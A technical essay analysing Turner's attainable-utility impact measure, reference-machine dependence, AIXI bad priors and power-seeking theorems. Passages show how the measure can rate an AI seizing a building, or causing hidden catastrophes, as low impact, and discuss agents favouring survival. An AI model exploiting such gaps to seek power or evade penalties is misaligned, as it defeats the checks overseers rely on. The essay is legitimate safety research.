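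If power were a single quantity, so that an action's effect on each goal was s(u) × r(a), the condition would always hold. It can easily fail when the sum includes all computable goals. In a simple case, the agent acts and then receives one last observation, a light that is red, blue or green. A goal is then a score for each colour, and an action matters only because it shifts the probabilities of the colours. Action a raises the probability of red by 0.3 and lowers that of blue by 0.3. Action b raises the probability of red by 0.01 and lowers that of green by 0.01. Nearly anyone would say that a does more. But one goal scores 1 for red or blue and 0 for green. Action a doesn't change its attainable utility, because the two shifts cancel, while b raises it by 0.01. On a machine W built around that goal, b has more impact than a once k reaches 8.

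In this simple case, a changes every goal at least as much as b does only if b's shifts are a multiple of a's, with a multiplier between −1 and 1. For example, b could be a lottery that has the same effect as a with probability 1/10 and otherwise no effect. If the shifts aren't proportional, there is some goal for which a's shifts cancel and b's don't.

Even an action that is certain to get the agent switched off may not have the largest measured impact. All goals score the empty history 0, so shutdown removes all of the agent's attainable utility for each goal. Another action changes the attainable utility for a goal by more than this if it more than doubles it, say from 0.1 to 0.3. If the reference machine gives such a goal a short enough program, the measure will rank that action above shutdown. Turner's aliens were supposed to share our notion of impact, but if they use a machine like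 this, they could have the same facts and formula as us and still disagree about whether ending all of an agent's projects matters more than helping with one of them.

### What every machine agrees on

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory usually deal with the choice of machine by proving only theorems that are true for every universal machine. The paper applies the same standard to its own theory, and counts a claim as a prediction only if it doesn't depend on the machine.

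By that standard, AUP's most general result is the agreement about which actions have zero impact, but it covers few actions. In the example with the light, an action has zero penalty only if it leaves the probabilities of red, blue and green exactly as they were. Almost anything a real robot does will shift some probability slightly, so the null action may be almost the only one with zero penalty.

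This standard gives different results for Turner's safety rules. The rule that stops the agent when the reference action has zero impact applies on all machines or on none. The rule against inflating the unit compares two positive penalties, the unit before the action and the unit after it, and which is larger can depend on the machine. The rule may therefore allow the agent to inflate the unit on one machine in a way that it would block on another.

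### Bad priors for AIXI

Researchers have studied a closely related problem for beliefs. AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, which Marcus Hutter proposed as a model of ideal intelligence. It gives every computable environment a prior weight, higher for simpler ones, and updates these weights as it observes the world. It takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Like AUP, it needs a reference machine to determine what is simple.

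The choice of reference machine matters little for pure prediction. When the task is to predict a computable sequence, changing the machine changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's behaviour has no such guarantee.

Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". They start with any computable policy, however foolish, and add one environment with a very large weight to AIXI's prior. While AIXI follows the policy, this environment produces the observations and rewards that the rest of the prior predicts. Once AIXI departs from the policy, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever. Suppose the environment's weight is 100 times that of everything else together. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 1/101, on a scale where the best possible value is 1, so AIXI follows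 the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. While it does, no observation can lower the environment's weight relative to the rest of the prior, because both make the same predictions.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform badly even at easy tasks. If a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets every third bit right has an average reward of 1/3. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can stick to that policy forever, although random guessing would average 1/2.

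Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The reference machine for this prior reads m extra bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions before they reach the environment. The extra bits are random under the prior, so nothing the agent does affects what it expects to observe, and every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural because it has no programs shorter than m bits and its design depends on m.

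The results most relevant to AUP concern a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed. An agent's score is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another machine. They also show that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine on which it scores close to the maximum.

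These results carry over almost unchanged, because the intelligence score and the AUP penalty have the same form. Each is a weighted sum, over all computable environments for intelligence and all computable goals for AUP, and a reference machine sets the weights. Leike and Hutter give AIXI a terrible score by putting nearly all the weight on one environment that punishes AIXI's first action and rewards any other. Machine W likewise puts a large weight on one goal. Comparing policies one environment at a time, without weights, doesn't help either. Leike and Hutter prove that if one policy does better than another in some computable environment, it does worse in a different one, so no ranking of policies holds under every choice of weights. AUP does slightly better, because some actions have zero impact and, in some pairs, one action changes every goal more than the other does.

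The two measures also share the idea of fixing one point on the scale. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mentions a proposal to choose a "symmetric" prior, so that an agent acting at random always has an intelligence of 1/2. Turner's unit similarly fixes the reference action's scaled penalty at 1/N on every machine. The scores of other policies and actions can still change with the machine.

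The results about behaviour carry over less well. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy, but a choice of goal weights can't do this to an AUP agent, because the weights affect only the penalty and the agent still pursues its own goal. Doing nothing also has a penalty of 0 on every machine. A bad machine can therefore penalize useful actions so heavily that the agent does nothing, or harmful ones so lightly that the penalty no longer restrains it. The second is worse, since the penalty is meant to prevent harmful actions.

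Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's trouble to a lack of exploration, as it never tries the actions that would show its pessimistic beliefs to be false. They cite a modified agent that explores more and whose performance approaches the optimum on average whichever machine it starts with, although some of its exploration may be extremely damaging or dangerous. This remedy doesn't work for AUP, because no amount of exploration would teach an AUP agent how much weight a goal should have.

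An AUP agent can also suffer from AIXI's original problem, because it needs a model of the world. If designers base the model on a universal prior, they have to choose a machine for beliefs as well as one for goals. A dogmatic model might predict that any action except the null action leads to permanent shutdown, and then the agent would never act, however sensible its goal weights were. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a notable case in which AIXI doesn't converge to acting optimally.

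### Can data wash out the choice?

Defenders of universal priors usually answer worries about the choice of machine by arguing that it stops mattering in the long run, because agents who start with different priors and update on the same evidence come to agree. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls this the "convergence reply" and explains the theorem behind it, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. The theorem applies when two priors give probability 0 to exactly the same events. As the evidence accumulates, the largest disagreement between them about any event then shrinks to 0, except on sequences that together have probability 0. Any two universal priors meet the condition, because each is at least some fixed positive fraction of the other.

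For AUP, the reply applies to the robot's beliefs but not to the weights on its goals. Suppose the robots on U and V have made a million deliveries and now have the same beliefs about the world, including that the short way lowers the attainable utility of "vase" by 0.6 and of "hall" by 0.1. The robot on U still calculates a penalty of 0.3125, and the robot on V still calculates 0.125, because they weight the goals differently. Evidence lowers the weight of hypotheses that predict badly, but goals make no predictions, so no observation can lower their weights in the same way.

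Unlike an AUP agent, AIXI can learn which reward function it faces, because it observes its rewards. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI's prior as covering reward functions as well as environments. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a version of AIXI without rewards, in which the designers supply a utility function over histories. In that version, observations update only beliefs about the environment. The goals in AUP's penalty are also functions of histories, and the agent receives no signal about which of them matter.

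The agent's data could affect the weights if each goal's weight depended on the length of the shortest program that computes the goal when given the agent's history as an extra input, instead of on K(u). Goals that are easy to describe in terms of what the agent has seen would then gain weight over time. But the invariance theorem for this kind of complexity also has a constant, which doesn't depend on the history and so doesn't shrink as the history grows. Machine W can also keep its one-bit program for u\* whatever the agent has seen. The two robots' weights would change with experience, but they wouldn't necessarily get closer to each other.

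A more ambitious way to use data, based on Young's work, is to put a prior over universal machines themselves. Each new sequence in a dataset then shifts weight towards the machines that predict such sequences well. The total excess error, compared with the process that generated the data, stays below a fixed bound, so the average error per sequence goes to 0 as the dataset grows. Someone must still choose the initial weights on the machines, and Young notes that the method depends on them just as the ordinary one depends on the machine. A more basic obstacle for AUP is that the method needs a sample from the distribution it is meant to learn, so the designers would need a sample of goals to learn a goal prior. If they collected the goals of real people, the data might well correct a bad machine, but the measure would then depend on human values, which Turner wanted to avoid.

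Even for beliefs, the reply does nothing about disagreement in the short run, as Neth points out. After a long string of zeros, most people expect another zero, but on a "gruesome" machine the simplest continuation may be a string of ones. A robot using such a machine might conclude from a thousand safe trips that the next one will break the vase, or from a thousand broken vases that the next will survive. An impact penalty has to work in the short run, since its purpose is to keep an agent's early mistakes small enough for people to correct.

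Convergence also mostly concerns what the agent actually observes. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. This is a serious problem for an AUP agent, which needs to know how well it could do on many goals it never pursues. A robot that only delivers parcels may learn everything about parcels and still be wrong about how well it could take over the building. Sterkenburg adds that for any two predictors of this kind, there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge, although Neth's theorem implies that the predictors themselves assign probability 0 to the set of such sequences.

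Neth's main objection is that nobody can use a universal prior, because no algorithm can compute one. The usual reply is to use a computable approximation, but an argument by Hilary Putnam shows that every computable prior gives probability 0 to some computable sequence. One can construct such a sequence by choosing, at each step, the bit to which the prior gives the lower probability. A different approximation may give that sequence a positive probability, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies to the two approximations, because they differ on which events have probability 0. Neth cites a later result, by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, that in such a case at least one of the priors gives a positive probability to polarisation, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement. One could accept only approximations that give probability 0 to the same events,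 but each would then rule out some computable patterns from the start, which universal priors were supposed to avoid.

The dilemma in Neth's title is that defenders of universal priors can have guaranteed convergence or a computable prior, but not both. They might reply that a computable approximation is only a tool for calculating what an ideal prior recommends. Neth grants that this would work if an agent could adopt an uncomputable prior, but doubts that any physical agent could.

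Goal weights have a similar problem, because Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable either. A real agent would have to stop searching for shorter programs, so two teams that use the same machine but stop at different times may give the same goal different weights. A real agent can also evaluate only finitely many goals, so all the others get a weight of exactly 0. If one team's list includes "hall" but not "vase", and the other's includes "vase" but not "hall", an action that breaks the vase and changes nothing else has zero impact for the first team and a positive impact for the second. So in any version of AUP that someone could run, observers may disagree even about which actions have zero impact.

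## What happens when every goal gets equal weight

These disagreements all come from giving some goals more weight than others, and equal weights look like the obvious way out.

### Why all computable goals can't have equal weight

There are infinitely many computable goals, so equal weights on them can't add up to 1, because the total is 0 if each weight is 0 and infinite if each weight is positive. Hibbard (2008) makes the same point about computable environments in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. If their total weight is finite, the weights have to approach zero as the environments get more complex.

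One could instead put the goals in a list, average over the first M with equal weights, and let M grow. But the result depends on the order of the list. Suppose that a list alternates between goals about vases and goals about halls, and that an action changes the attainable utility of every vase goal by 0.6 but doesn't affect the hall goals. The average change approaches 0.3. Because there are infinitely many goals of each kind, another list can contain the same goals but have two vase goals for every hall goal, and its average approaches 0.4. The natural order is by program length, which depends on the reference machine.

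A finite horizon solves the problem. If the agent has finitely many actions and observations and a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many histories, and a goal is a table with one score for each. We can draw each score independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, which favors no table over any other. (A score with infinitely many random digits isn't computable, but rounding all scores to ten digits fixes this and changes attainable utilities by at most 10^(−10).) We call this the uniform prior. It still depends on the horizon and on which histories count as different, but not on the choice of a reference machine.

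### Eight futures

To see how the uniform prior affects AUP, suppose a robot will have three steps left after its next action and can go left or right at each one. It then has n = 8 action sequences to choose from, and because the environment is deterministic, each sequence leads to exactly one history. A random goal gives these eight histories independent scores, and the goal's attainable utility is the highest of them. The probability that all n scores are below x is x^n, so the highest score is n/(n+1) on average, or 8/9 here.

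Average attainable utility is 8/9 whether the robot does nothing or burns down the building, as long as it still has eight action sequences afterwards. A measure that subtracted one action's average from the other's would therefore give every action that leaves eight sequences an impact of 0. The impact would also be 0 if the scores were not uniform but all came independently from some other distribution, because the average highest score would still depend only on the number of sequences.

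AUP seems to escape this, because it takes the absolute difference for each goal before averaging. If burning the building helps one goal by 0.2 and hurts another by 0.2, the changes cancel in the averages but add up in the AUP penalty. The penalty's size depends on how many of the robot's possible histories the action changes. AUP scores only the part of the history after the action, so if the robot would see the same things on the sequence left-left-left whether or not it had acted, both cases count as the same history and get the same score.

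Let k be the number of action sequences on which the robot's later observations would be different because of the action. The robot can reach n − k histories either way, k only if it acts, and another k only if it does nothing. The absolute difference between two numbers is twice the larger one minus their sum. Here the larger number is the highest of n + k independent scores, so on average

    Penalty = 2(n+k)/(n+k+1) − 2n/(n+1) = 2k / ((n+k+1)(n+1))

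With n = 8, this gives the following penalties.

| What the robot does | Histories changed (k) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Moves a box that it could never see again | 0 | 0 |
| Starts a fire in a room that it could look into in only one of its futures | 1 | 0.022 |
| Repaints a wall that it would see in half of its futures | 4 | 0.068 |
| Makes one pixel of its camera image flicker from now on | 8 | 0.105 |
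| Destroys the city in full view of its camera | 8 | 0.105 |
| Gets itself switched off | n/a | 0.889 |

The flickering pixel has the same penalty as the destruction of the city, and nearly five times the penalty of the fire. This is because a random table gives unrelated scores to two histories that differ by one pixel, just as it would if everything in the picture had changed. Since k can't be larger than n, a change that shows up in every future already has the largest penalty possible for an agent that stays switched on.

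The commenter who expected random goals to reward configurations of air molecules also suggested a partial remedy, which relies on the fact that an agent that can't see air molecules can't tell their arrangements apart. In the example, a blurrier camera would make the flicker invisible and reduce its k from 8 to 0. But the commenter pointed out that some things people care about are also hard to perceive, such as a poisonous gas in the room. A camera too coarse to show the pixel may well be too coarse to show the gas, and then releasing the gas would count as having no impact as long as nothing visible followed.

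The averages can differ if the environment is random, though not in a helpful way. Suppose the robot can keep its camera on falling snow for the rest of the three steps, and that a huge number of snow patterns are equally likely. Whatever the robot does afterwards, its expected score on a random goal averages over all those patterns and is close to 1/2. Attainable utility drops from about 0.89 to about 0.5, so the penalty is about 0.39, almost four times the penalty for destroying the city. In this example, the measure mostly depends on how predictable the robot's observations are.

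### Shutdown stands out by convention

Shutdown has a penalty of 0.889, equal to the robot's average attainable utility, only because AUP scores the empty history 0. If AUP had no such rule, and a switched-off robot kept producing a record of its chosen actions next to blank images, there would be eight records with eight random scores. Shutdown would then have a penalty of 0.105, like everything else.

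With the rule in place, shutdown dominates the measure more and more as the horizon grows. An action that changes all n histories has a penalty of roughly 1/n, while the penalty for shutdown approaches 1. A robot with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps has n = 10^20 action sequences. An action that raises the robot's chance of shutdown from zero to one in a billion and changes nothing else has a penalty of about 10^(−9). That is a hundred billion times the penalty for destroying the city in plain view, assuming the destruction doesn't affect the chance of shutdown.

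Destroying a city would probably affect the agent's chance of being shut down, because people tend to switch off machines that cause such harm. Turner writes in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that most actions change the probability of shutdown at least slightly, and he counts this as an advantage. If people leave the agent on as long as it behaves well, it has a reason to avoid anything they would disapprove of. He adds that it would do small bad things only if it were practically sure that nobody would find out. Under equal weights, the penalty would depend almost entirely on how people react to what they notice, so a hidden catastrophe could pass as low impact.

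Shah thought the same effect could keep the agent from being useful. He wrote that people may be used to the reference action, while every other action makes them slightly more likely to turn the agent off. In that case, the agent can take only the reference action. With the numbers above, if making a paperclip doesn't change the chance of shutdown, the unit of impact is about 10^(−20), so even a one-in-a-billion change in that chance exceeds any budget below a hundred billion paperclips.

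### Back to a flat penalty

If we ignore shutdown and assume that the robot would see the paperclip in all eight futures, making the paperclip has a penalty of 0.105, which is the unit for scaling. Any action that leaves a visible trace in every future therefore has a scaled penalty of exactly 1/N. If N is 10, each such action has a scaled penalty of 0.1, regardless of what else it does.

This penalty makes the robot save steps. Suppose every step of a delivery leaves such a trace and adds 0.1 to the penalty. The short route through the vase takes three steps, and the long route around it takes five. The short route scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the long route scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the robot breaks the vase. Without the penalty, it would have no reason to prefer either route, so the impact measure itself leads it to choose the harmful one.

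If the robot would never see the paperclip again, k is 0 for the reference action, and so is the unit. Turner's safety rule then gives every action except the null action a penalty of 1.01. This is Shah's flat penalty, which he thought met nearly all of Turner's desiderata. He used it to argue that the list was missing a requirement that the agent be able to do things. He suspected that no measure could be objective, safe and useful at once.

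One of those desiderata, "scope-sensitive", is that the penalty should be proportional to the size of the impact. It's hard to see how a constant penalty can meet this unless all actions other than doing nothing have impacts of the same size. Shah half-seriously defended the constant penalty by saying that it is natural to call anything that differs from inaction impactful. The uniform prior has nearly the same effect, since it gives the same penalty to all actions that leave a trace in every future.

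Turner found that AUP also turns into a flat penalty if an agent suddenly gains perfect control over every particle in the universe. Such an agent could undo anything, so no action would change its attainable utilities. The unit would therefore be 0, and the penalty of 1.01 would make the agent do nothing. He counted this as passing a test that other researchers had set for impact measures, but called the result trivial.

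One suggested change to AUP would make the penalty exactly constant. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Turner's post argued that a goal's score should be allowed to depend on the whole action-observation history, because utility is about the state of the world, which the agent's latest observations may not settle. But the history after an action always differs from the history after the null action, because only one contains the action. So k = n for every action, even one that has no effect on the world. Moving the box that the robot never sees again would also have a penalty of 0.105.

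### Goals about actions and goals about observations

Turner later studied random goals in his work on instrumental convergence, to learn when most goals give an agent reason to stay switched on and gain power. He found that this tendency can be extremely strong when the goals depend only on the agent's observations, but disappears when they depend on its actions and observations together.

His example is an agent that looks at a small black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", meaning its later actions no longer affect what it sees. Suppose a dead agent has only one possible future sequence of images, while a live one can still bring about eight.

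For goals that score sequences of images, average attainable utility is 1/2 after dying and 8/9 after surviving. A random goal also favours survival with probability 8/9, because each of the nine independently scored sequences is equally likely to score highest, and the agent must survive to reach eight of them. Turner's example runs for 50 steps, which allows so many sequences that hardly any goal favours dying.

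If goals score actions as well, a dead agent still has eight possible histories, because the record includes the pixels it chooses to flip even though nothing happens. Average attainable utility is then 8/9 whether or not the agent dies. Turner's proof doesn't need random scores. For any two first moves, the histories that follow one can be paired with the histories that follow the other. If the first move is strictly better under some goal, swapping the scores within each pair gives a goal under which the second is strictly better. So for every goal, each move is strictly better than the other under exactly the same number of rearrangements of its scores. Turner concluded that an agent with a typical goal of this kind would look as if it were twitching at random.

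AUP's goals are functions of action-observation histories, so the problem with equal weights applies to AUP. Turner may have partly recognised this in 2018, when he wrote that for sufficiently intelligent agents one could "just drop in a few observation-based utility functions". He has since called his essay on histories correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, because a trained AI system doesn't optimise its reward function in the way the theorems assume. That reason doesn't apply to AUP, which is defined in terms of how well an agent could do on each goal by pursuing it optimally.

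Restricting the prior to observations fixes part of the problem. Dying would have a penalty of 2 × 9/10 − 1/2 − 8/9, or 0.411, without any convention about empty histories. A pixel flicker that changes all eight sequences of images would still have a penalty of 0.105, so the measure now penalizes losing all control about four times as much as the flicker.

AUP with equal weights does much worse with gains in control. Suppose an agent seizes the building, so that it can bring about 64 sequences of images instead of 8, all of them new. The penalty is 2 × 72/73 − 8/9 − 64/65, or 0.099, slightly less than for the flickering pixel. Even with infinitely many sequences the penalty would be only 1/9, because the agent could already expect to find a sequence with a score of about 0.89, and more choice can't raise the score above 1. Most random goals do favour the seizure, since the best of all 72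 sequences is one of the new ones with probability 8/9. But AUP averages the size of the changes, which is small, rather than counting how many goals benefit. This is a serious failure, since impact measures exist largely to prevent takeovers.

Other work also suggests that power can't replace a complete measure of impact. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) studies agents in finite decision trees with arbitrary utilities on the final outcomes. It proves that neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal ranks all of an agent's options. It also argues that such results are more likely to predict the behavior of artificial agents that have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

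A reader of Turner's essay recalled an experiment in which a chess program gave every position a random value, and versions that searched further ahead consistently beat versions that searched less. The deeper versions tended to choose moves that left their own pieces with more legal moves, because the best of many random values is usually higher than the best of a few. Mobility is useful in real chess, so the program played better even though its values were random. The advantage would have disappeared if the program, like Turner's dead agent, had assigned values to complete records of the moves it tried to make instead of to positions.

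It is easy to switch from one kind of goal to the other by accident. Turner notes that if an agent observes its own previous action, its goals are in effect over action-observation histories again. A robot that sees a detailed log of its actions therefore has worse goals for measuring impact than a robot that doesn't. The same problem arises when an agent sees the entire state of a world whose dynamics can be reversed, because different actions then lead to different states at every step.

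Goals that score single states lie in between. They favour survival, but less strongly than goals about whole sequences of observations, since there are far fewer states than sequences. (Turner's later gridworld agents used uniformly random goals of this sort.)

### States that record the past

The same difficulty affects Turner's formal measure of power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In the standard version, every state gets a random reward, and a state's power is measured by how well an agent starting there could do on average by acting optimally.

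In an online discussion of that work, a commenter objected that this kind of power is the same everywhere in some environments. If each state contains a record of everything the agent has done, the agent never returns to an earlier state and no two paths meet, so the possible futures form a tree. If the agent also has the same number of actions at every step, the tree looks the same from every point, so every state has the same power. Turner agreed with this.

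The commenter then argued that adding a log of the agent's actions turns any environment into such a tree, even though the log affects nothing else. He thought it would be absurd if keeping a log removed agents' reasons to seek power.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) helps explain how the log has this effect. In its account, the idea underlying Turner's theorems is that agents tend to avoid states that lead only to themselves. Shutdown is normally such a state, but with a log it isn't, because each pointless action the agent takes after shutdown adds a line and so creates a new state with a new random reward.

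Turner answered that adding the log changes the goals. Goals carried over from the original world don't depend on the log, and they still favour survival. The constant result comes from drawing new random rewards for every combination of world and log, and most of the resulting goals depend heavily on the log. He also thought the log was odd, because a security camera stops recording what a robot does once the robot has been blown up, while the commenter's log goes on recording choices that have no effect. The commenter replied that a world can record the past without a special device, as any reversible deterministic world does if different actions have different effects.

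Turner seems right that ignoring the log restores the usual reasons to seek power. But ignoring it means giving zero weight to nearly all the goals on the new states, and the uniform prior was attractive because it didn't select among goals. The problem is worse for AUP than for the power measure, because AUP's goals are about histories, so it has a log in every environment. Turner suggested that a simplicity prior might select the goals instead, though he didn't find it obvious that it would.

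### Two precedents from measures of intelligence

The same problem has arisen with Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, which is a weighted sum over environments. Hibbard replaced its infinitely many environments with finite-state machines, gave equal weight to all machines of the same size, and required that a machine never return to a state it has left. Every agent then has the same intelligence, equal to the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a highly capable agent and one that always takes the same action both score 1/2.

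For any state and action, the proof again pairs each machine that gives a reward of 0 there with an otherwise identical machine that gives 1. An agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches that state, and since it can never return, the two rewards are equally likely at that point. The same is true at every step, so nothing the agent has learned helps it. If machines could return to earlier states, the agent could try an action, see the reward and repeat the action if the reward was 1. Hibbard thought it realistic to assume that they never return, since the second law of thermodynamics keeps the physical universe from ever repeating a state exactly. This assumption plays the same part as the log in the commenter's objection.

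Hibbard also asked whether some universal machine would make all agents almost equally intelligent under the original measure. He could nearly build one, but different finite machines can behave identically, and the measure counts each behaviour only once. Goals don't have this problem, because different tables of scores are different goals. Suppose there are 2^m tables, with scores rounded to a fixed number of digits. We can build a machine that computes a table when its input is a 0 followed by that table's m-bit number, and that imitates an ordinary universal machine when its input starts with a very long run of ones. Each table then has a weight of 2^(−(m+1)), the tables together have a weight of 1/2, and all other goals together have almost none. The simplicity prior on this machine is practically the uniform prior, up to a constant factor. So a designer who gives the tables equal weight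 hasn't really avoided the choice of machine, because choosing this very strange machine would give the same weights.

This kind of cancellation can also happen when the weights are unequal. Alexander and Hutter, in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, let environments punish agents with negative rewards, and pair each environment with a "dual" that flips the sign of every reward. They modify a universal machine so that every program must start with one of two keywords, which determine whether the signs are flipped. An environment and its dual then have the same complexity and therefore the same weight, although simpler pairs still get more weight than complicated ones.

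On such a machine, any agent that ignores its rewards has an intelligence of exactly 0. An agent that always presses the same button may earn 0.7 in some environment by luck, but it earns −0.7 in the dual environment, and the two cancel. Alexander and Hutter regard this as desirable because blind luck shouldn't count as intelligence. They offer the symmetry as one answer to Leike and Hutter's question about what properties a good reference machine should have.

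This kind of cancellation would be a defect in an impact measure, but giving opposite goals equal weight doesn't cause it. Suppose that "the vase is standing" and "the vase is broken" have equal weight. A robot next to an intact vase can achieve either, so both have an attainable utility of 1. After it breaks the vase, the first falls to 0 and the second stays at 1, so nothing cancels the loss. Attainable utility assumes that the agent pursues each goal as well as it can, whereas the agents whose scores cancel do the same thing whatever the rewards are.

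Turner's symmetry swaps the histories after one action with the histories after another. If every goal has the same weight as its swapped version, this symmetry erases impact, because the average attainable utility is the same after both actions, even if unrelated goals have very different weights. The uniform prior has this symmetry for any two actions that leave the agent with equally many histories. A simplicity prior has it only if the swapped goals are exactly as complex as the originals, and a program usually needs some extra bits to carry out the swap.

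## Whether simplicity weighting restores the lost differences

The defence of a simplicity prior depends on scrambled goals needing extra bits to specify. If goals about lights, heat and fuel have shorter programs than their scrambled versions, the prior gives them more weight, which breaks the symmetry that made actions look alike under equal weights.

### Short programs and random tables

A random table gives unrelated scores even to histories that differ in one pixel, which a short program can't do for many histories at once. With scores rounded to ten digits, a table for eight histories takes about 266 bits to write down. A typical table therefore has a weight of about 2^(−266) or less, compared with 2^(−30) for a goal with a 30-bit program.

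The tables still matter as a group, though, because there are about 2^266 of them. Suppose the instruction "read the following digits as a table of scores" takes 15 bits. Each table has a program of at most 281 bits, so together they weigh at least 2^266 × 2^(−281) = 2^(−15), as much as one 15-bit goal. This part of the prior adds about 3.2 × 10^(−6) to the penalty for the flickering pixel and the same amount to the penalty for destroying the city. Any difference between the two penalties has to come from goals with short programs of their own.

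One such goal scores the average brightness of the robot's last image, and another scores 1 if the top-left pixel of that image is white. Destroying the city fills the air with smoke and lowers the attainable brightness from 0.9 to 0.3, but the robot can still point its camera so that the top-left pixel is white. If that pixel is the one that flickers, and it is black in the last image, the flicker lowers the attainable utility of the pixel goal from 1 to 0 and barely affects brightness. If the brightness goal takes 12 bits and the pixel goal takes 15, destroying the city has 4.8 times the penalty of the flicker. If the lengths are swapped, the flicker has about 13 times the penalty of destroying the city. The simplicity prior does give the two actions different penalties, but which penalty is larger depends on which goal's program is three bits shorter. A program that reads one corner pixel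 may well be shorter than one that averages a million pixels.

The prior does better with a pixel somewhere in the middle of the image. Specifying one pixel among about a million takes about 20 bits, so a goal about a typical pixel has about a millionth of the weight of a similar goal that needs no address. Many trivial changes affect only low-weight goals like this one. A smear on the lens that keeps every pixel from being pure white is also trivial, but it affects all 2^20 pixel goals at once. Each has 2^20 times less weight, so together they weigh as much as one goal without an address.

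Giving simple goals more weight also helps raise the impact score of takeovers, which was lower than the flicker's under equal weights. A goal such as "every light in the building is off at the end" may be out of the robot's reach until it seizes the building, and the goal's attainable utility can then rise from 0 to 1. A few such goals with short programs would give the seizure a much higher score than the flicker.

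Whether simplicity weighting restores the lost differences depends largely on how much weight the prior gives to goals that power helps achieve. Turner, Shah and a commenter named Ofer argued about this in the comments on Turner's posts about power-seeking.

### The price of a permutation

Turner's theorems rely on swapping the scores that a goal gives to different futures. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* shows that certain symmetries in the environment are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power. Take again the agent that has one possible future if it dies and eight if it survives. If a goal gives its highest score to the future in which the agent is dead, swapping that score with the score of each living future in turn gives eight new goals, all of which favour survival. If every goal has equal weight, the eight new goals together weigh eight times as much as the original.

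A reader asked whether these results would fail under a Kolmogorov prior. Shah thought their size would change but the overall conclusion would not. For every goal that doesn't favour power, he wrote, there are N goals that do, and each is more complex by at most a small constant, because a program can compute the original goal and then apply the permutation.

Ofer, who had also raised the objection about logs of actions, replied that specifying the permutation takes too many bits. If it takes n bits, each variant's weight is 2^n times smaller than the original's. The N variants together outweigh the original only if N × 2^(−n) is greater than 1, so n has to be less than log2(N). With N = 8, that means fewer than 3 bits. But a program that picks one permutation out of N needs about log2(N) bits to identify it, plus more for the instructions that carry out the swap.

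If the instructions take 10 bits, the variants have the following combined weights, with the original goal's weight as the unit.

| Cost of each variant | N = 8 | N = 2^20 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra bits (equal weights) | 8 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 bits, as Shah first assumed | 1/128 | 1,024 |
| 10 bits plus log2(N) bits to pick the permutation | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 |

N cancels out in the last row, so the variants built this way have a combined weight of 2^(−10), no matter how many more futures survival offers. Giving some permutations shorter labels doesn't raise this total, because Kraft's inequality then requires longer labels for the others.

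Shah accepted the correction and added a term for log2(N). He still expected a similar conclusion, since the argument now gave only a lower bound and he saw no reason to think that the true weight of the power-seeking goals was that low. Ofer answered that the constant wasn't small either. To apply the right permutation, the program has to contain a representation of the environment, and even for a very simple environment that takes well over 100 bits. He granted that the variants might have shorter programs, but the proof didn't show it. Shah then retracted his original claim.

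### Searching for the permutation

Turner had published a more careful version of the argument, which uses only one permutation, so the program does not have to specify which of N to use. In this version, an environment is a graph with a point for each state and an arrow for each action. Suppose the part of the graph that the agent can reach by surviving contains a copy of the part it can reach by dying. A program can try permutations one after another until it finds one that maps the smaller part onto its copy, and then apply that permutation to the goal. The search may take a very long time, but Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of the program.

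The permutation turns different goals into different goals. If the search and the swap take c bits, then

    weight of goals that favour power ≥ 2^(−c) × weight of goals that don't

With c = 15, and with 60% of the weight on goals that don't favour power, at least 0.002% is on goals that do. Turner thought this bound was too low by several orders of magnitude. He said he couldn't prove that goals that favour power have at least half the weight, because some universal reference machines might make the other goals especially simple to express. Machine W is an example, since it can give any chosen goal a one-bit program. If that goal favours dying, at least half the weight is on goals that don't favour power.

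The proof also had a gap, which Turner later acknowledged in a correction. He had treated c as the same for all environments, but the search program needs the environment as an input, and the length of that input counts towards the goal's complexity. If it didn't, every string would count as simple, because a short program that copies its input can produce any string. The bound therefore gets weaker as environments get more complex. If a description of the environment takes 10,000 bits, the bound guarantees only a factor of about 2^(−10,000).

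Designers could possibly repair AUP by measuring each goal's complexity given the agent's existing model of its environment, without counting the model's length. This would make c small again, but it would also shorten the program for an unhelpful goal, which scores 1 if the agent's observations are exactly what they would have been had it done nothing. The program could compute those observations from the model, whereas without the model it might have to contain whole images. In a deterministic environment, this goal's attainable utility drops from 1 to 0 after any action that leaves a trace in every future, so the goal adds as much to the penalty for the flicker as to the penalty for destroying the city.

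Turner hoped to tighten the bound by using more permutations, since at least half of the permuted versions of any goal favour power at least weakly, and these versions can't all be complex. He left this open, and the label problem limits how much it could achieve. The factors 2^(−length) for all the permutations add up to at most 1, so the guaranteed weight of a goal's permuted versions can't exceed the weight of the goal itself. For power-seeking goals to outweigh the others, many of them need short programs that don't work by permuting another goal.

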